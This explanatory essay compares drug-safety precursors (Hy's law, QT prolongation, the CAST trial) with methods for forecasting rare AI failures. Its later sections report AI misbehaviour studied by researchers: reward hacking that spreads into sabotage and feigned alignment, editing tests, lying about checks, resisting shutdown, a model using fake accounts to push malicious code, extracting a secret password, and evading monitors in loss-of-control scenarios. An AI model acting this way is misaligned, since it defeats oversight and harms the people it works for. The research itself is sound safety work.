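One way to estimate the risk of a severe event that is too rare to observe is to count a milder, more frequent one. Hy's law does this for fatal liver injury, and road safety researchers do something similar with near-crashes. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, near-crashes happen roughly 10 to 15 times as often as crashes, but they are a powerful tool for studying crash risk only if researchers can validate the link between the two.

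A milder event can stand in for a severe one as its precursor if it meets seven conditions:

1. It lies on the path to the severe event.
2. It is more frequent than the severe event, by a roughly known factor.
3. That factor is similar across the whole class, such as all drugs that injure liver cells.
4. It rarely happens without the suspected cause, or researchers have measured how often it does.
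5. Observers can detect it reliably.
6. Researchers have checked the link against past cases whose outcomes they know.
7. Nobody has suppressed the milder event while leaving its cause in place.

A precursor that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful. If the factor varies widely, for example, the precursor may show that a danger exists but not how many people it will harm.

### How well Hy's law meets the conditions

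| Condition | Hy's law |
|---|---|
| On the path | Yes for most liver-cell injury, but not for bile duct injury (avacopan) or mitochondrial failure (fialuridine) |
| Known factor | Yes, about ten |
| Similar across drugs | Only loosely, as the contrast between halothane and erythromycin showed |
| Background rate | Low once a panel has excluded other causes, and a control group gives a check |
| Reliable detection | Good for the blood tests, weaker for the judgement of what caused the injury |
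| Checked on past cases | Good for patients, weak for drugs, because few drugs with Hy's law cases reached wide use |
| Not suppressed | Partly, because trial doctors stop the drug early |

Raised ALT alone would be a worse precursor, because it is not always a step toward liver failure. The US National Academies note that ALT can exceed 20 times the upper limit of normal without any liver cells dying, for example in people with anorexia nervosa or uncontrolled type 1 diabetes.

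Stopping the drug early only partly breaks the condition about suppression, because it removes the cause of injury for the trial patient but not for later users whose blood nobody tests. A medicine that cleared bilirubin from the blood without healing the liver would break it completely, because Hy's law cases would disappear from the trial while patients' livers went on failing.

### The QT interval and torsades de pointes

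Regulators also use a lengthened QT interval as a precursor for a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and then reset electrically. Some drugs slow the resetting, usually by blocking a potassium channel called hERG, which lengthens the interval. This makes the heart more prone to torsades de pointes, a fast rhythm whose ECG trace seems to twist around the baseline. A short episode causes dizziness or fainting, but a longer one can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless someone reverses it promptly.

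Trials very rarely record torsades, even for drugs known to cause it. A longer QT interval usually causes no symptoms, but researchers can measure it in a few dozen volunteers.

Regulators learned the importance of the QT interval largely from terfenadine, an allergy drug sold as Seldane. The FDA approved it in 1985, and it was the first antihistamine in the United States that made patients no sleepier than a placebo. An enzyme normally converts almost all of the drug into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. Liver disease and several common antibiotics and antifungals interfere with this conversion, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and blocks the heart's potassium channels.

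Doctors recognised the first case of torsades from terfenadine in 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. A case published the next year, described in FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, involved a 39-year-old woman who had been fainting for two days. She was taking terfenadine and had also treated herself with the antifungal ketoconazole. Her QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds (ms). Values above 500 ms are a particular concern.

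An experiment confirmed the interaction. Researchers gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole. The QT interval lengthened in all six, and four had to stop taking ketoconazole within a week (NEJM Journal Watch, 1993).

*Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* (Pater, 2005) reports that cardiologists examined ECGs while the company was developing terfenadine but missed the drug's effect on the QT interval. The effect was easy to miss because ordinary doses lengthened the interval by only about 6 ms. The danger was concentrated in people who could not break the drug down, so an average across other patients gave little sign of it.

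Warnings reduced the danger but did not remove it. FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997) describes three letters to health professionals and a boxed warning added in 1992. Doctors still prescribed the dangerous combinations, and pharmacists' computer checks did not catch them all. Patients kept leftover pills for the next allergy season, when they might be taking an antibiotic. Pharmacists filled 6.5 million prescriptions for Seldane (terfenadine) products between January and November 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review.

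FDA proposed withdrawing terfenadine in January 1997, six months after approving fexofenadine, which offers essentially the same benefits without lengthening the QT interval. Until then, FDA had considered terfenadine's risks acceptable.

### The 10-millisecond test

In 2005 regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) on a common way to test new drugs for this effect. The American version is FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). Its main test is the "thorough QT study", usually done in healthy volunteers.

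Researchers compare the new drug with a placebo and with a control drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 ms. If they fail to detect the control drug's effect, the study cannot show that the new drug has none. At each time point, they subtract the average change on placebo from the average change on the new drug, then take the largest difference. The study is negative if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 ms.

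Suppose the largest difference is 6 ms, with a standard error of 2 ms. The upper limit is 6 + (1.645 × 2), or 9.3 ms, so the study is negative. With a standard error of 3 ms, the limit would be 10.9 ms and the study would be positive, although the estimated effect is the same.

Such small differences are hard to measure. The QT interval varies with posture, meals and the time of day, and it shortens as the heart speeds up. Researchers therefore convert it to a corrected value, QTc. The two best-known formulas, in which RR is the time between heartbeats in seconds, are:

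*Fridericia: QTc = QT / RR^0.33*

*Bazett: QTc = QT / RR^0.5*

At 75 beats per minute, RR is 0.8 seconds. A QT interval of 380 ms then gives a QTc of 409 ms by Fridericia's formula and 425 ms by Bazett's. This 16 ms gap is larger than the effect the study is designed to detect, so a drug that speeds up the heart can seem to lengthen QTc only because researchers used Bazett's formula. Regulators now regard Bazett's formula as inferior and no longer ask for it routinely.

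The 10 ms limit is meant to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms. FDA based it on experience with earlier drugs:

| Average lengthening | What was known about torsades in 2005 |
|---|---|
| About 5 ms or less | These drugs do not appear to cause it, though the risk may just be too small to detect |
| Between 5 and 20 ms | Inconclusive, but some of these drugs have been linked to dangerous rhythms |
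| More than 20 ms | Substantially more likely, and trials may record dangerous rhythms |

### Why a longer QT interval is a weak predictor

The QT interval meets several of the conditions well. It is on the path to torsades, researchers can measure it carefully, and the placebo group shows how much it varies without the drug. But nobody has a figure for it like the one-in-ten ratio of Hy's law, and the relationship between a longer interval and torsades differs greatly between drugs. Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, often lengthens the interval to more than 500 ms but rarely causes torsades.

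One reason is that hERG is only one of several channels that control how the heart resets electrically after each beat, and a drug's effects on the others can alter the risk of torsades. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, a 2026 review, credits hERG screening with effectively ending the approval of drugs that cause torsades, but says it also flags drugs that pose no such risk. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline E14/S7B*, a comment on the draft rules likewise calls a small lengthening of QTc a sensitive but not specific marker of torsades.

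FDA therefore does not treat a positive study as proof that a drug causes dangerous rhythms. It usually asks for more ECGs in later trials, though it may refuse approval if the effect is large. The QT interval is used to decide which drugs need closer study, whereas Hy's law cases are also used to predict how many deaths a drug will cause.

In *FDA's insights* (2025), Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, all FDA staff, analysed 424 reports on QT studies that the agency had reviewed since 2016. Seventy of them (17%) involved drugs that lengthened QTc. They state that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the agency adopted the 2005 rules, although the article they cite for this dates from 2013. They also mention scientists' concern that companies may be abandoning promising drugs over QT effects. As with Hy's law, the absence of withdrawals does not show how many safe drugs were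 abandoned. But false positives are easier to find with QT, because FDA approves some drugs that lengthen the interval, such as the painkiller oliceridine, and doctors can then see what happens to patients.

### How regulators test for torsades now

Regulators have responded to the weak specificity by combining the QT interval with evidence about how the drug acts on the heart. The current rules are in FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), which the agency published in October after ICH approved the text in August. For an ordinary small-molecule drug, a company can draw on three kinds of evidence:

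- Tests on cells show what concentration of the drug blocks half of the current through the hERG channel. Dividing this by the concentration of unbound drug in patients' blood gives a safety margin, which the company compares with the margins of drugs whose torsades risk is known.
- A study in animals shows whether the drug lengthens QTc at concentrations higher than patients will reach.
- ECGs from early trials in people show how QTc changes as the concentration in the blood rises. The upper limit for the effect must be below 10 ms at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach.

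That highest concentration has to allow for whatever raises it most, such as kidney disease or another medicine. A drug that, like terfenadine, becomes dangerous when another medicine raises its concentration would therefore be tested at the raised concentration.

The early trials can replace a thorough QT study. They need no control drug if volunteers reach about twice the highest concentration expected in patients, or if the cell and animal tests both indicate a low risk. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023.

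Ji and colleagues give the example of nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid. Its QT study had only ten volunteers, who reached 1.5 times the highest concentration expected in patients. The upper limit for the effect on QTc was below 10 ms, but the concentration was not high enough for the study to omit a control drug.

Laboratory evidence filled the gap. Monkeys showed no QT lengthening at twice the expected concentration. In cell tests, the highest concentration of nirmatrelvir blocked only 12% of the hERG current, so its safety margin was more than 44. Three reference drugs that lengthen the QT interval had margins of 3, 22 and 59. Nirmatrelvir's margin exceeded all three only after researchers extrapolated to the concentration that would block half the current, which gave a margin between 173 and 2,726. The range is wide because the extrapolation was uncertain,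 but even its lower end was well above 59.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats and killed patients

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the damaged ventricles. These beats are a risk factor for death, and doctors often treated them with drugs (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Suppressing the beats seemed likely to prevent some deaths, because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation.

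The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this idea in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in June 1987 at 27 centres. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to see whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only those patients entered the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

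In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final count for these two drugs, after an average of ten months, was:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

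Patients on the drugs were about 2.4 times as likely to die (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 3.7). There was one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, which also proved harmful. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it.

The condition about suppression failed most clearly, because the drugs removed the extra beats but not the damage to the heart. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and areas that were still short of blood. The original investigators did not know the mechanism. The extra beats may also have been largely a sign of the damage rather than a cause of death. If so, suppressing them would have done little good,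 but this alone cannot explain why deaths rose, so the drugs must also have harmed patients in another way.

Counting milder events would not have revealed this harm. Deaths from abnormal rhythms were more common on the drugs than on placebo, but fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. These milder events look like natural precursors of a fatal arrhythmia, so the result shows why researchers need to check a plausible link against known outcomes.

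CAST's result may not apply to every heart patient either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Why proving a benefit takes more than giving a warning

Even after CAST, extra beats can serve as a warning, since patients who have many of them after a heart attack are at higher risk. The mistake was to treat the beats as a surrogate, a measurement that replaces survival or health as proof that a treatment works. Hy's law instead uses its blood tests as safety biomarkers, which indicate the likelihood, presence or extent of harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) lists aminotransferases and bilirubin as examples.

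A more general version of the formula for severe DILI shows why a surrogate has to meet a higher standard:

*deaths = (number of people with the marker × share of them who die) + deaths by other routes*

To warn that a drug will kill people, a reviewer needs evidence about only one way it causes death. If the drug causes the marker in more people and some of them die as a result, the drug kills people, even if it also saves lives. Regulators can weigh any such benefit separately.

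To prove that a drug saves lives by reducing the marker, researchers have to account for every important way the drug could affect deaths. Fewer people with the marker will mean fewer deaths only if the share of them who die does not rise too much and the drug does not cause as many deaths in other ways as it prevents. In CAST, 2.2% of the placebo patients died of abnormal heart rhythms. Even if the drugs had prevented every such death, an increase of more than 2.2 percentage points in other deaths would have outweighed the benefit.

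The consequences of a mistake differ too. A false warning can deprive patients of a useful drug or force a company to run another trial, while a false proof of benefit can lead doctors to give a harmful drug to many people.

The same reasoning applies when a company cites a lack of Hy's law cases as evidence that its drug is safe. Even if the trial is large enough for that lack to be meaningful, it covers only injuries that pass through liver-cell damage with jaundice. To show that the drug will not cause liver failure, the company would also have to rule out the ways fialuridine and avacopan harmed the liver.

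## Forecasting rare AI failures from measured probabilities

Like drug companies, developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, test far fewer cases than will occur after release. They may test a model on thousands of prompts, but after release it may answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to produce compliance with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million prompts without a failure would still be compatible with 3,000 failures per billion.

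AI testers have one advantage over doctors. They can estimate how likely a prompt was to produce a harmful reply even if it produced a safe one. If a trial patient's liver stays healthy, nobody can rerun the trial to see how close that patient came to an injury. But a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so testers can send it the same prompt thousands of times and count the harmful replies. Developers can also read the probabilities directly.

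### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an earlier version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For each of three very small models, they estimated how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's first choice. The prompts came from eight precisely defined sources, such as random strings of Spanish words. The models always output their first choice, so only the prompt was random.

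To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each source. They selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

One approach, importance sampling, samples more of the prompts that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for the bias. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in the original source, each time it produces the token counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Researchers fit a statistical distribution to these numbers and extrapolate to values they have not seen. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

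Importance sampling fails if the search never finds a prompt that produces the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that correction, methods based on activations scored best, though the best activation method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

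All these results concern a single token. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, developers worry more about long replies and sequences of actions.

### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended this kind of forecast to full-sized models and longer outputs. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the probability that one fixed prompt makes the model produce a given behaviour. It has five steps:

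1. Estimate *p* for each prompt in a random sample. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If many different replies would count, sample repeatedly and record the share that do.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but the score can take any value.
3. Take the ten highest scores. If the sample has *M* prompts, estimate that a share *S* = *i*/(*M* + 1) of all prompts would score above the *i*-th highest.
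4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, by setting *S* = 1/*n*. This gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

Suppose a cookery assistant should always answer in English but could occasionally begin a reply with "Bonjour". Its developer tries 999 prompts and gets English replies to all of them. The token probabilities show that the riskiest prompt has a 1% chance of producing "Bonjour" and the tenth riskiest has a 0.03% chance. If the eight prompts between them lie on the line through these two points, *a* is −4.07 and *b* is −13.12.

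| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.09 | 0.03% | Measured (tenth highest) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Measured (highest) |
| 10,000 | −0.96 | 7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.39 | 23% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 43% | Forecast |

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.57 to the score. Among a million prompts, the riskiest would have roughly a 43% chance of producing a French greeting. Jones and colleagues call this the worst-query risk. The line can also give the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. About one prompt in 2.2 million would have more than a 50% chance of producing "Bonjour".

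Their third measure, aggregate risk, is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once. It can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample roughly follows a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share of values above *ψ* shrinks exponentially as *ψ* rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Largest values can also follow two other distributions, for which the logarithm does not fall in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve with training, which is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether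 it works.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to be useful assistants. These 2024 models are now several generations old. Another Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would respond with one specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

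They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of using only the top ten. A log error of 1 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average log error | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
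| Behaviour frequency: average log error | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk: average log error | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The straight line did better on every measure and produced fewer underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts also reduced the average log error for worst-query risk from 2.0 to 1.3.

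Seventy-two percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was a factor of 50 because some forecasts missed badly. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. Many of those misses may not matter much, since confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion would rarely change a developer's decision.

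A single exact sentence is also a poor measure of danger, because a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies per prompt and counting those that contained a key word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest probability in the test would not rise. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

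The researchers also tested whether a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast would be most useful. In those cases, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions, the baseline had a slightly smaller error (6 points against 7). They also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

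None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion in deployment would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

### Tests on newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the worst-query forecast on eleven newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others. The models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the researchers found no trend with size.

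They identify three sources of error. Chance affects which prompts make the top ten, and usually makes the forecast too high. The true relationship may curve rather than be straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also miss a rare kind of prompt, which makes the forecast too low.

A forecast can go wrong when the test misses a rare kind of prompt, as a harmless game shows. The model has to keep a password secret while users try to extract it. Most attempts are moderately difficult to resist, but 0.32% contain text optimised by a computer search to make the model reveal the password. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, in which case the line describes only the ordinary attempts. The 891 prompts that represent deployment usually include at least one.

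Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. But training might suppress the warning while leaving the problem in place, like a medicine that clears bilirubin without healing the liver. The score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve it by revealing the password later. The researchers checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 full replies before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none afterward.

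Other researchers have improved the first step, estimating the elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' activations to make harmful replies more common, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the original models would produce them. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. This makes it practical to count any harmful reply instead of one fixed sentence, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

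The altered model must also fail in every important way the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become highly unstable or collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures.

Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. But the task was fairly easy, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set and most requests probably appeared in both. The researchers had randomly split reworded versions of the same 309 requests between the two sets.

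### When users' prompts differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same source. They acknowledge that this may not hold, because attackers adapt to each model and users find new uses for it. A model could also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. In one case, this raised the probability that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. In the password game, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attempt and the deployment prompts from the other types. They also proved that, in a large enough deployment,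 two sources of prompts that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can have very different worst cases.

An estimated failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the source of the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificial prompts would cause excessively long replies in ten openly available models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers can use the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, but the researchers warn against treating them as rates in actual use.

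The most direct remedy is to test on what users have recently asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they compared these predicted rates with the rates in real use. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

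The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. Their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

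Simulating real use makes the prompts more representative, but it only counts the failures that appear and does not extrapolate to rarer ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Applying the straight-line forecast to recent conversations could help with both unrepresentative prompts and rare failures, but it would still miss new kinds of prompt.

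### The same behaviour or a milder one

These methods all measure the behaviour the developer is worried about, including on prompts where it is unlikely. For example, a prompt with a 1% chance of producing "Bonjour" and one with a 43% chance can both lead to the same greeting. Hy's law instead counts a milder event, and most cases never become the fatal injury that regulators are worried about.

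The medical equivalent of an elicitation probability would be a test showing that one trial patient had a 1 in 50 chance of fatal liver failure and another had a 1 in 50,000 chance. Doctors have no such test, so they need a precursor. AI developers who can measure the probability of a severe behaviour do not have to show that a milder behaviour leads to it. They must instead assume that the riskiest prompts in a small test show how risky the worst prompts in a much larger group will be.

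| Method | What researchers measure | How far it has reached | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | How often random prompts produce one token | About 1 in a billion, in very small models | Longer outputs, and prompts outside the defined source |
| Jones and colleagues | The probability of a chosen behaviour on each test prompt | Up to 900 times as many prompts as in the test | Behaviour nobody specified, and rare kinds of prompt |
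| Hy's law | Patients with a milder injury | Deaths about ten times as rare as the injury | Injuries that take another path |

Testers can measure a severe behaviour directly only if they can describe it in advance, create the situation in which it would occur and recognise it in the output. This is feasible for a forbidden sentence or a multiple-choice answer. It is much harder for sabotage that an AI model carries out over weeks, because each attempt could involve thousands of steps and testers would have to repeat the whole situation many times. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and left longer interactions to future work. If developers cannot measure the probability of a severe behaviour, they would need to find a milder one that is common enough to count.

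## Whether milder AI misbehaviour predicts severe misbehaviour

AI models misbehave in minor ways often enough for developers to count. They cheat on tasks, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. They tell small lies, such as claiming to have run a check they skipped. They also exceed their permissions, for instance by using a password without authorisation. Any of these could serve as a precursor if it reliably predicted how often severe misbehaviour will happen.

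The severe event is loss of control, which has not happened yet. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI systems operating outside effective control, when regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

Some AI misbehaviour is much worse than cheating on a test but still far short of loss of control. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts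 to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, grades such incidents on two scales in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026): how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how deceptive it was. Researchers could set thresholds on these scales to define a precursor, much as the FDA's thresholds define a potential Hy's law case. But nobody knows which scores, if any, predict loss of control.

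### A test on 400 simulated cases

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They reasoned, partly from criminology, that loss of control requires three things at once: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to act on it, and the ability to escape monitoring. They divided these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking skill and deception, and measured them in 13 models using 29 tasks, mainly from existing benchmarks.

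A model's overall score is its scores for motive, capability and evasion multiplied together, so a very low score on any one keeps the overall score low. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.10. The actual overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

The researchers then tested the same models on 400 longer simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In some, an agent could shut down a rival program or hide something from the people it worked for. GPT-4.1, an older model, reviewed the record of each run. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and GPT-4.1 missed it.

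Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between score and average failure rate (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. This interval is probably too narrow, because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may behave similarly.

The score was less accurate for particular scenarios. Across the 260 model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57. The scores account for about 70% of the variation in failure rates between models, but only about a third of the variation between pairs. The short tests are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting which scenarios a given model will fail in.

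Capability alone does not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure.

However, the correlation does not give a progression ratio, because it would still have been 0.84 if every model's failure rate had been a thousand times lower. The failures were also common. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, failed in 32% of cases. The study therefore compares frequent events with each other and does not test whether either kind can predict a rare one.

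The simulated failures may also differ from what models would do in real use. Some scenarios pushed the agent to misbehave. In one, the instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of dangerous code and leave this out of its report. A model that obeys is dangerous when someone gives it such orders, but it might never do so unprompted. Huang and colleagues also built the scenarios from the same aspects they had measured in the short tests, which makes a correlation more likely.

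Real monitoring could be better than one review by an older model, or worse if a company runs too many agents to check. Huang and colleagues acknowledge they could not compare their scores with real outcomes, because loss of control would become fully visible only after containment had failed.

### Whether bad traits occur together

Minor misbehaviour could still be a useful warning if models that cheat in small ways tend to be untrustworthy in general. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found evidence of this. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where it could earn a high score by cheating, which is known as reward hacking.

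Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Two models could therefore cheat equally often while one was much more likely to commit sabotage, and a developer who measured only cheating could not tell which. Halothane and erythromycin differed in a similar way, but they are different drugs, whereas here changing the training instructions was enough to produce the difference.

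Ordinary safety training separated the traits in another way. It made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have found little wrong.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found evidence both for and against a general trait. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, so good behaviour had carried over from a different task. But training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their behaviour on that test and not on separate audits. A low rate of minor misbehaviour can therefore mean that a model has improved in general or only that it has learned to pass one test.

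### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the misbehaviour the company has observed separately from misbehaviour it may have missed. It claims that the expected harm from the known kinds is low, and that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have an undiscovered, severe tendency to act against people's wishes in most situations. It makes a separate argument about tendencies that appear only in certain situations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic set out its argument about misbehaviour more formally than its arguments about automated research and weapons.

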